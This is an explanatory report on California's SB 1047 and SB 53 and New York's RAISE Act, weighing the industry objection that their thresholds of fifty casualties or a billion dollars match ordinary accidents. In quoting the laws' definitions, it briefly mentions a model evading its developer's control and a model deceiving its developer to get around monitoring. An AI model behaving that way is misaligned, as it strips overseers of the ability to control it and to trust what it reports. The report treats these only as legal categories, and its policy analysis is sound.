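# The industry objection that AI catastrophe laws cover accident-scale harms

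## What do these laws count as an AI catastrophe?

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California and New York wrote a new kind of safety law for artificial intelligence (AI). The laws cover the few companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, and they address a narrow class of very large harms, such as a biological attack that a model helped someone prepare. The drafters separated these harms from lesser ones partly by setting a severity threshold, which is the number of casualties or amount of damage above which the law treats a harm as catastrophic.

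The three most important measures are California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the state replaced nearly all of its text the following spring.

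Trade groups, venture investors and AI developers objected that losses on the scale these measures specify, such as fifty casualties or a billion dollars, happen in ordinary accidents and are not catastrophes. They also objected that lawmakers were holding AI to a standard that they don't apply to other general-purpose technologies, such as electric motors and computers.

How fair either complaint is depends on the wording, and the wording moved a good deal from draft to draft.

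### The threshold in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, centered on a model's "hazardous capability". *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, explains that this meant a capability to enable harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without the model. The last condition tests marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what search engines and other existing tools make possible.

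By June the drafters had moved from the capability to the harm itself. The new term was "critical harm". In the version that both chambers passed in late August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model had to cause or "materially enable" one of the following:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
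- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Each entry describes a way harm could occur. A loss of any size that occurred another way fell outside the definition, except where the loosely worded fourth entry might have covered it.

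SB 1047 left "mass casualties" undefined, so a developer could not tell from the text whether ten deaths would be enough or a thousand would be needed, or how injuries would count. The fifty-person figure comes from the later laws. A complaint about size could therefore challenge only one number in SB 1047, the $500 million damage threshold, which did not apply to the weapons pathway.

The final bill kept the idea of marginal risk as an exclusion. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if someone combined the model with other software and the model had not materially contributed to what the software could then do. The dollar figure was to rise each year with California's consumer prices.

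### Fifty people, a hundred people, a billion dollars

SB 53 put a number on the casualties. The enacted text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk", and the definition has several parts. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The developer's work on the model, or its use or release of the model, must "materially contribute" to the harm, a weaker link than being its sole cause. The harm must be death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it. It must arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model must do one of these things:

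- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's list has no open-ended fourth entry. The law keeps an exclusion for information that is already public in substantially similar form, and it excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in share value does not count toward the threshold, even if a developer's mistake causes billions in stock market losses.

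Summaries of SB 53 often shorten the casualty test to "fifty deaths", but the test also counts serious injuries, so fifty-one serious injuries and no deaths would meet the casualty threshold. Even official papers make this mistake. A September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes catastrophic risks in its opening synopsis as those that would result in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", though the next page gives the definition with serious injury included. Neither SB 53 nor the New York law defines a serious injury, which leaves some room for argument about how low the threshold is in practice.

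The same committee's earlier *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July 2025, gives the casualty figure as 100 people, not 50. Both figures are correct, because that paper analyzed the bill's text of 8 July and the September one analyzed the text of 5 September. Over the summer the drafters widened the bill by halving the casualty figure, but they narrowed most of the rest of it. The July text had also counted harm from a single "scheme, or course of conduct", words that the enacted law lacks. Suppose a model stole small sums from a great many people over a year. The July wording would have made it fairly easy to add the thefts together to reach a billion dollars, but under the enacted wording someone would have to show that they were all one incident.

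New York changed its number in the same way. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version that passed in June 2025, defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. The harm had to come about through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or criminal conduct by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention. The act also limited a developer's responsibility for what other people did with a model. A developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could have prevented or reduced the harm.

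The New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act in 2026, repealed the 2025 article and replaced it with a definition of catastrophic risk that follows California's almost word for word. The new definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, through the same three pathways. The 100-person threshold sometimes quoted for the RAISE Act comes from the repealed text.

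### Who is covered, and what they must do

All of these texts identify the models they cover by the amount of computation used in training. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps). SB 1047 used the term "covered model" and added a cost test. The developer is the company that trains the model, not a business that builds a product on someone else's model or a person who uses one. SB 1047 also counted a company as a developer if it retrained an existing model on a large enough scale.

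| Measure | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, or of costly retrained versions | Reasonable care against critical harm; no release at unreasonable risk; published safety plan; yearly outside audit; incident reports within 72 hours | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% |
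| SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety plan and compliance with it; a report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text (replaced) | Developers with a frontier model and over $100 million in total training compute cost | Published safety plan; safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk; incident reports within 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
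| RAISE Act, 2026 text | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; a disclosure statement filed with a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |

The largest difference in the table is between a duty of care and a duty to publish. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, means taking the precautions that a sensible person would take given how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. An earlier version of SB 1047 set a standard that sounded stricter. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the June 2024 text required a safety plan giving "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final bill dropped that phrase and listed four factors, none of them conclusive, for a court to weigh in deciding whether a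 developer had been careful enough: the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

SB 53 has no such standard. A large developer must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and then do what it said. No provision forbids releasing a dangerous model. The Assembly committee called this a "very light-touch approach" in its September paper and noted that the drafters had removed a planned requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Both enacted laws penalize only large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, for breaking these rules. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report and notify the state of incidents.

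Some duties and penalties apply even when the harm falls below the severity threshold. Under SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control over a model that causes a single death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. SB 1047's penalties similarly applied to a violation that caused any death, bodily harm or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The developer had to guard against the risk of mass casualties, but a violation could be fined without them. For a newly trained model that had just crossed the $100 million line, the maximum fine was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

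### What became of the bills

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, mainly because of which models it covered. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he questioned whether regulation should be based on a model's cost and the computation behind it. He warned that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was working in a high-risk setting, making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He said it instead applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their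 capabilities were heading.

None of these reasons concerns the size of the figures. Newsom did not argue that $500 million was too low or that mass casualties were too ordinary to legislate about. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". A year later he signed SB 53, which still selects models by computing power and sets an explicit, fairly low number for casualties. The biggest change between the two bills was the duty they placed on developers.

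The California Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It became law on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047, and took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but this review does not cover the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Unlike SB 1047, the law does not adjust its dollar threshold for inflation, so the threshold will fall in real terms unless the legislature raises it.

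New York Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. The law firm Davis Polk explained that her approval was conditional on the legislature passing agreed amendments to bring the act closer to California's law. She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. The Assembly version of the amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, sets a starting date of 1 January 2027. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, has since used figures of similar size but attaches a different duty to them.

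## Who made the objection, and what did they say?

The objection that these laws treat accident-sized losses as catastrophes is hard to find in the opponents' letters. Trade groups, investors and developers wrote at length against SB 1047 in 2024 and the RAISE Act in 2025, but mostly about vague wording, liability for other people's conduct, and harms nobody had yet seen. They said almost nothing about whether $500 million or a hundred casualties was the right threshold.

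### The opponents

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the broadest coalition. In March 2024, CalChamber (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI safety was a federal matter and that SB 1047 would add to a confusing mix of rules. Before the final vote in August, the coalition summarized its case to legislators in CalChamber's *Floor Alert*. On 6 September, CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on behalf of fourteen organizations, including TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the National Venture Capital Association. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a separate national lobby, had already requested a veto in its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). It called the requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal work.

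The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was the most combative of the investors. It has over $35 billion in committed capital, and its funds hold stakes in nearly a hundred AI companies. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, one of its partners, Midha (2024), urged founders and engineers to lobby against the bill. On 2 August, a16z (2024) sent Wiener a fourteen-page letter, partly to answer his charge that the firm's public statements were misleading. Four days later, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the bill would drive startups out of California.

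The developers disagreed with one another. Meta, Google and Microsoft wrote to legislators. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. On 21 August OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company had not criticized a single provision.

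On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. A month earlier, Anthropic (2024) had refused to support the bill unless legislators made a long list of changes. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) shared the aim of responsible development but worried about the bill's effect on open-source developers, who publish their work for anyone to use and modify.

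Opponents of the RAISE Act made much the same case a year later. *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, by the law professor Martin Ebers, criticized the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. It appeared on the Disruptive Competition Project, a site run by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which was one of the fourteen organizations behind CalChamber's veto request.

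An opponent could make four separate complaints about how these laws define a catastrophe:

- the figure is too low to mark one;
- the definition, or the duty attached to it, is too broad or too vague;
- developers have to answer for other people's misuse;
- the harms are theoretical.

The table shows which of these complaints appear in ten of the documents.

| Document | Figure too low | Too broad or vague | Others' misuse | Harms theoretical |
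|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midha, June 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2024 | No | Yes | No | No |
| a16z, August 2024 | No | Yes | In part | No |
| NVCA, August 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, August 2024 | No | In part | No | No |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, August 2024 | No | In part | No | No |
| CalChamber, August 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
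| CalChamber, September 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disruptive Competition Project, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The figure is too low

None of the ten documents contains the claim that $500 million, $1 billion or any number of casualties is too small to count as a catastrophe. The comparison of the threshold with a familiar disaster, such as a bus crash or a chemical plant fire, is a reconstruction of the argument and doesn't appear in any of them either.

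CalChamber came closest to making this objection. In both August and September, it complained that the definition of critical harm covered "automated phishing campaigns" as well as weapons of mass destruction. Phishing means sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. CalChamber was right that the definition didn't exclude phishing. A campaign that a model ran with little human oversight could count, because phishing is a crime when a person does it. But it would count only if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, a condition CalChamber left out. With that condition included, the complaint is that a $500 million fraud doesn't belong in the same law as a nuclear weapon. CalChamber never argued for that claim, which is much less obvious than the complaint it made.

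The opponents' letters often use the word "threshold", which can mislead a reader looking for this objection. When a16z attacked the bill's "arbitrary and shifting" threshold, it meant the training cost and computing power that bring a model under the law, not the amount of harm the law covers. The firm argued that the computation used in training was growing about fourfold a year, so a threshold meant for the largest developers would soon cover startups. It cited 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that would cover today's smartphones.

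Accidents come up once, when Midha compared the bill to making carmakers pay for every crash by a driver who had modified the car. His point was about who is to blame, and he said nothing about how many people the crash hurts.

Anthropic's July letter is the best evidence that the $500 million damage figure wasn't what bothered the industry. Anthropic proposed more than a dozen changes, two of which would have narrowed the definition of critical harm by excluding authorized military and intelligence operations and deleting the "vague catch-all" entry for other grave harms. It didn't ask to raise the figure, though that would have been an easy way to narrow the bill further. The letter noted that under Anthropic's proposal a catastrophe would still mean mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage.

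The number attracted hardly any more attention the following year, when SB 53 made it explicit. The Transformer article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the bill's opponents complained, mostly in private to Wiener's office, about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

Some people raised the objection in online discussion of SB 1047 in 2024, but the organized opposition didn't take it up. One commenter pointed out that several past cyberattacks had cost more than $500 million. At least one supporter of the bill also thought the threshold was too low, and suggested limiting the biological and nuclear part of the law to attacks that could kill over a million people.

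A careful opponent could argue that a catastrophe is a harm too large for courts, insurers and safety inspectors to handle in the usual way, and that these institutions already handle accidents that injure fifty people or destroy a billion dollars of property. A law that applies at that size would then be a law about ordinary accidents, and fear of something far worse couldn't justify its special duties.

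The argument works only if accidents of this size are common enough to call ordinary and if size alone makes a harm catastrophic under these laws. The second premise is shaky because the drafters also required the harm to come about through one of the listed pathways, and a bus crash normally doesn't.

### The definition is too broad or too vague

Opponents complained most often about breadth or vagueness. Their argument starts with fair notice, the idea that a company can obey a rule only if it can tell in advance what the rule requires. On this view, a company that can't tell will overspend on precautions, hold back useful products or move elsewhere.

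The longest version came from a16z. It objected that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence used words such as "outputs" and "environments" without defining them and might have covered ordinary software. It also objected to "reasonable assurance", then the bill's standard, because the drafters had said only that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The firm added that courts can strike down vague laws, particularly those with criminal penalties.

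Meta was more worried that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing in the bill. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener that legislators were "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Anthropic, which wanted some kind of law, agreed that the science was young. It reported that its executives had spent months drafting the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

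Before the final vote, the drafters met part of this complaint by replacing reasonable assurance with the more familiar standard of reasonable care. CalChamber still objected, asking whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer couldn't completely rule out a third party later using it to cause a critical harm. This is a good question, because after a biological attack a jury might well decide that any risk at all had been too much. The bill's list of factors partly answered it by requiring courts to compare a developer's safety plan with those of similar companies, but no court had ever judged such a plan.

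Other statements about breadth were wrong. NVCA told legislators that the bill aimed to prevent models that cause "any kind of foreseeable harm", but the bill listed only a few pathways to harm. NVCA also quoted the "hazardous capability" test in August, although the drafters had replaced it by June.

Ebers accurately reported the thresholds set by the New York legislature, 100 people or $1 billion, and didn't dispute them. Writing for the Disruptive Competition Project, he argued that the risks of a general-purpose model depend on what people later do with it, so at the time of release they are "largely speculative, diffuse, and unmeasurable". If he is right, raising the thresholds would not help, because a developer who can't estimate the chance that a model will help to kill a hundred people can't estimate the chance for ten thousand either.

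In the nine documents about SB 1047, the opponents also never complained that the bill's definition gives no number for "mass casualties", which is its most obvious gap. Companies seriously worried about the size of the harm would surely have asked how many casualties the legislature meant.

### Developers answer for other people's misuse

The complaint about misuse doesn't depend on the severity threshold. If it is unfair to hold a developer responsible for a stranger's crime, it is unfair whether the crime kills fifty people or fifty thousand.

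CalChamber gave the most concrete example in its August appeal. It said that SB 1047 would hold a developer liable for what followed if someone else trained its released model further on data about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that the developer had never used. It compared this to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build an unreasonably dangerous car around the engine. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, drew a similar comparison with electric motors. Midha called models "neutral pieces of technology", no different from databases, and concluded that there should be "zero liability at the model layer".

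This argument holds only if developers cannot foresee or prevent what other people do with a model, and the law already deals adequately with the people who do the harm. a16z argued for the second condition, pointing out that making weapons of mass destruction, making bioweapons and carrying out large cyberattacks are already federal crimes, so new rules aimed at the technology would add little. a16z is right about the criminal law, but prosecution comes after the attack and gives a developer no reason to check beforehand whether its model could help an attacker.

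Anthropic rejected the premise that developers can't prevent misuse. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, it wrote, a court would be right not to blame the laptop's maker, who has no realistic way to stop it. AI systems are different because they are intelligent, and a developer can in principle train them to refuse. Anthropic concluded that a model's developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. Anthropic would itself be liable under this principle, so it had good reason to look for flaws in it, and its view deserves more weight than a bystander's.

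This reply is weaker for models that a developer publishes in full, because anyone with a copy can train away the refusals. NVCA raised this case, objecting that a developer would have to vouch for a model "even if someone removes all the protections". The Markup reports that Meta, which publishes its Llama models, made a related argument that developers would stop releasing their work if they had to answer for every use of it. The complaint about misuse is therefore strong for open models, but much weaker for models that run only on the developer's own servers.

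Many opponents also described the duty as stricter than it was. CalChamber wrote of guarantees and of holding developers "automatically liable", while the final text required reasonable care. In June Midha said that developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly be used for the listed harms. By August his firm was quoting the clause in which the drafters said they did not require certainty. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter, circulated by the startup investor Y Combinator, warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed this, and The Markup traced the claim to a provision that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing. New York's legislators narrowed the duty further in the 2025 RAISE Act by limiting a developer's responsibility for other people's conduct.

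Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, gave a blunter answer. Gandhi told The Markup that the bill held technology companies to "the same standards that pretty much all other products are", and that the companies found this terrifying because they weren't used to liability.

### The harms are theoretical

Midha dismissed safety concerns about AI as "largely science fiction and theoretical". CalChamber told Newsom that legislators were regulating a technology that didn't exist yet, for threats that "in no way appear to be imminent". The premises are that nobody had used an AI model to cause mass casualties, that lawmakers should wait for evidence before imposing duties, and that acting early has real downsides and only speculative benefits. In *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post about the 2025 bill, a critic wrote that the bill's definition of catastrophic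 risk "falls short", that the risks were small, and that the bill wouldn't reduce them much.

The two sides were closer on the facts than this language suggests. Anthropic also described the catastrophes as "still hypothetical" and said current systems were in most cases incapable of them. It drew the opposite conclusion because it thought capabilities were advancing in a way that made such harm likely in the near future. In August, citing its work with experts in biological defense and cybersecurity, Anthropic said serious misuse could come "in as little as 1-3 years". That window runs to August 2027. So the dispute was mainly about whether to legislate on the basis of a forecast. The absence of past disasters can't settle that, particularly for a technology that was changing so quickly.

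CalChamber was also inconsistent. It called the weapons risks "speculative", but in the next bullet point it complained that the bill covered only expensive models and would leave critical harms from cheaper ones "unchecked". The second complaint has little force if the harms are speculative.

### Holding both positions at once

Calling these harms theoretical is in tension with saying that they are no bigger than ordinary accidents, because theoretical harms haven't happened and ordinary accidents happen all the time. If legislators had answered the complaint about size by raising the threshold to ten thousand deaths, the harms would have become more theoretical. Lowering the threshold to match harms that AI had already caused would have made a catastrophe law cover minor incidents.

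An opponent can still hold both positions consistently by saying that losses of this size are common but AI hasn't caused them. On this view, familiar institutions already deal with losses of fifty casualties or a billion dollars, and nobody has shown that AI models make them more frequent. None of the organizations above combined the two positions this way, but the combination is better than either position alone.

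It also differs from the objection about the figure because it depends on marginal risk, which SB 1047's drafters had taken into account in both the first and last versions of the bill. A higher figure wouldn't satisfy someone who holds the combined position, but evidence about how much models help attackers might.

The combined position also has a weakness. If large losses are already common, a tool that makes them even slightly more likely will cause a lot of damage, even without a far-fetched scenario. Midha conceded as much about cyberattacks, saying that the methods were the same as before but that AI models might be letting bad actors increase the "speed and scale" of their attacks.

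## Are fifty casualties or a billion dollars the scale of an ordinary accident?

Accidents that kill more than fifty people at once are rare in the United States. Accidents that kill or seriously injure more than fifty are more common, as are accidents that destroy half a billion dollars of property. The strength of the objection therefore depends on which part of the severity threshold it is applied to. The laws also include tests other than size, but this objection concerns size.

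### How often one accident kills more than fifty people

An airliner can carry hundreds of people, so aviation is the most likely place to find an accident that kills more than fifty. In November 2001, an American Airlines jet crashed in New York and killed 265 people. For the next 23 years, no air crash in the United States killed more than fifty. A commuter flight crash near Buffalo in 2009 killed fifty, one short of the number SB 53 requires. Then, in January 2025, a collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter over the Potomac River in Washington killed 67.

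The gap is longer for railways. A commuter train derailed at Woodbridge, New Jersey, in 1951 and killed more than eighty people, and no American train accident killed as many as fifty in the seven decades that followed. Scaffolding on a cooling tower at Willow Island, West Virginia, collapsed in 1978 and killed 51 workers, and no American industrial accident killed more than fifty people in the next 45 years.

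Road crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year, but only a few at a time. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated a crash in which a box truck crossed the centerline of a highway and hit a bus taking 14 workers to a solar farm. Six people on the bus died, eight had serious or minor injuries, and the truck driver was seriously injured. Even if all eight injuries on the bus were serious, the crash would have caused only 15 deaths and serious injuries.

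No accident in these four fields killed more than fifty people in the United States between 2002 and 2024. Some accidents in buildings were deadlier. A nightclub fire in Rhode Island killed 100 people in 2003, and the collapse of an apartment block in Surfside, Florida, killed 98 in 2021.

### A bus crash, two industrial disasters and a cyberattack

On the night of 14 May 1988, a drunk driver going the wrong way on an interstate near Carrollton, Kentucky, hit a church bus head-on. The collision punctured the bus's fuel tank, and fire engulfed the bus. According to the NTSB's *Pickup Truck/Church Activity Bus Head-on Collision and Fire*, the bus driver and 26 passengers died, 34 passengers had minor to critical injuries, and six escaped unhurt. The property lost was a few vehicles. This is one of the deadliest bus crashes in American history, and its death toll is just over half the threshold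 of fifty.

Industrial accidents come much closer to the dollar threshold. In June 2019 a corroded pipe elbow ruptured at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery. Explosions threw a 38,000-pound piece of equipment across the Schuylkill River, and more than 5,000 pounds of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid escaped. Over 117,000 people live within a mile, but nobody died. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Final Report into 2019 PES Fire and Explosion in Philadelphia* (2022) puts the property damage at $750 million, which is $250 million below SB 53's threshold. Steve Owens, then the board's interim head, called the accident one of the costliest refinery disasters worldwide in decades.

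Three years later, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers who worked there and caused about $597 million of damage (Insurance Journal, 2024). The damage from both refinery fires exceeded the $500 million threshold in SB 1047, but neither fire reached the threshold in SB 53, which the drafters doubled to $1 billion.

The explosion at West, Texas, killed many more people and cost much less. On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertilizer company detonated its store of ammonium nitrate, killing 12 emergency responders and three members of the public. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) records more than 260 injured, an early estimate of $100 million in property damage, and total losses of nearly $250 million. According to KXXV's *Final report on West Fertilizer Explosion released*, the board called it one of the most destructive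 incidents it had ever investigated.

Luck kept the death toll down. The explosion came shortly before eight in the evening, when the schools were empty. During school hours, about 665 students could have been in the two worst-damaged school buildings. A railcar loaded with more than 100 tons of the same fertilizer also toppled over but did not explode.

The NotPetya cyberattack is the only one of these cases to pass $1 billion. The destructive malware spread around the world in June 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) attributes it to Russian military intelligence officers and alleges nearly $1 billion in losses to just three victims: a Pennsylvania hospital group, a FedEx subsidiary and a large drugmaker. The White House cited "billions of dollars in damage", and CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers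 for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites estimates of up to $10 billion worldwide. Prosecutors didn't allege any deaths, although the hospital group lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week.

The online commenter who said in 2024 that past cyberattacks had cost more than $500 million was therefore right. But the White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, so it is a poor example of an ordinary cyberattack.

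| Case | $500 million | $1 billion | More than 50 deaths | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrollton bus crash, 1988 | No | No | No (27) | Unclear: at least 28, at most 62 |
| West fertilizer explosion, 2013 | No | No | No (15) | Depends on what counts as serious |
| Philadelphia refinery fire, 2019 | Yes ($750 million) | No | No (none) | No |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Yes, on total losses | Yes, on total losses worldwide | None alleged | None alleged |

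### Counting serious injuries

SB 53's casualty figure includes serious injuries as well as deaths, which brings it much closer to accidents that happen every few years. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines jet struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco, killing three people and seriously injuring 49. That is far fewer than fifty deaths, but the combined count of 52 is high enough to meet SB 53's figure.

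The Carrollton crash may or may not have caused more than fifty deaths and serious injuries. Twenty-seven people died and the pickup driver was seriously injured, so at least 23 of the 34 injured passengers would also need to have been seriously injured to bring the total to 51. The NTSB's summary groups all injuries from minor to critical together, so the number of serious injuries can't be determined from it.

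At West, 15 people died, so it would take 36 serious injuries to bring the count past fifty. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that health officials recorded 21 fractures or dislocations and six burns. Those would bring the count to 42 at most, since some patients had more than one injury. But the officials also recorded 53 brain injuries or concussions, which would bring the count past fifty even without the fractures and burns.

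So whether West crosses SB 53's casualty threshold could depend on whether a concussion is a serious injury, which the law leaves open. Other California laws differ on this. The Penal Code's section on battery lists both concussion and bone fracture as examples of serious bodily injury. Under the state's workplace safety law, the test is mainly whether the injured person had to stay in hospital for treatment, and most of the patients at West went home after their first visit. A developer reading SB 53 can't tell which approach a court would take.

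### Counting damage

SB 53 counts only property and doesn't mention lost wages, lost sales or the cost of disruption to other businesses, which can be larger than the physical damage. The Philadelphia fire also led to a bankruptcy and the loss of more than 1,000 jobs, according to WHYY's *PES refinery explosion investigation says EPA should scrutinize deadly chemical hydroflouric acid*. A total that included lost pay and lost refining profits might well exceed $1 billion. The $597 million figure for Toledo, however, includes "loss of use", so the physical damage was smaller, perhaps below $500 million.

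The choice of what to count matters most for cyberattacks, because they destroy few physical things. NotPetya infected more than 40,000 machines at the drugmaker Merck, according to New Jersey Courts. SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim* reports that Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion in an insurance claim. That is more than prosecutors alleged for all three victims combined.

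Merck made the claim under its ordinary property insurance. The *Merck Opinion*, an appeal court's decision in the dispute, quotes policies that covered "physical loss or damage to property". The insurers relied on an exclusion for hostile or warlike action, but the court ruled for Merck. So a future court could plausibly treat a wrecked computer network as damaged property, particularly under SB 53, which includes intangible property. It is less clear that sales lost while the network is down would count.

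Losses to other companies are even further from property damage. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, traced how NotPetya's disruption spread from the companies it hit to their customers. They found that this spread amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold, and that customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most. An attack could therefore do several billion dollars of economic harm but less than $1 billion of property damage.

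The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exclusion of lost share value among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. The exclusion makes the threshold harder to reach. For example, whatever the Philadelphia refinery's owners lost on their stakes in the company would not count.

### Inflation

SB 53's dollar figure is fixed, so rising prices alone can carry an accident past it. Suppose that prices rise by 3% a year, and that a fire would have destroyed $750 million of property when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Ten years later, the damage from an identical fire would be:

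$750 million × 1.03¹⁰ ≈ $1.008 billion

The second fire passes the threshold even though it destroys no more than the first. The real Philadelphia fire was in 2019, and prices have risen so quickly since then that a repeat in 2026 would cost more than $900 million. Inflation will therefore make the complaint that the law covers accident-sized losses more accurate over time for the damage threshold, but it doesn't affect the casualty threshold.

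### What other bodies call a catastrophe

Organizations that record disasters mostly use much lower thresholds. EM-DAT, an international disaster database run from a Belgian university, includes events that kill at least 10 people or affect at least 100. The reinsurer Swiss Re's yearly review lists catastrophes that leave at least 20 people dead or missing, or injure at least 50. Property Claim Services, which tracks large losses for American insurers, has long used $25 million of insured damage, a fortieth of SB 53's figure. The casualties at Carrollton and West would meet both EM-DAT's and Swiss Re's thresholds.

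These comparisons are limited, because including a modest harm in a law imposes costs on somebody, while including a modest flood in a database does little damage. Bodies that plan for national emergencies have a better reason to reserve the word "catastrophic" for the worst cases, and some do. In the British government's 2023 National Risk Register, a death toll is catastrophic only above 1,000, and 51 deaths would be "moderate", the third of five levels.

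Estimates of catastrophic losses from cyberattacks are also higher than SB 53's $1 billion threshold. When asked in an interview what such losses would mean, Dan Garcia-Diaz of GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, cited a 2020 review by the federal cybersecurity agency. Its scenarios ranged from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion per event.

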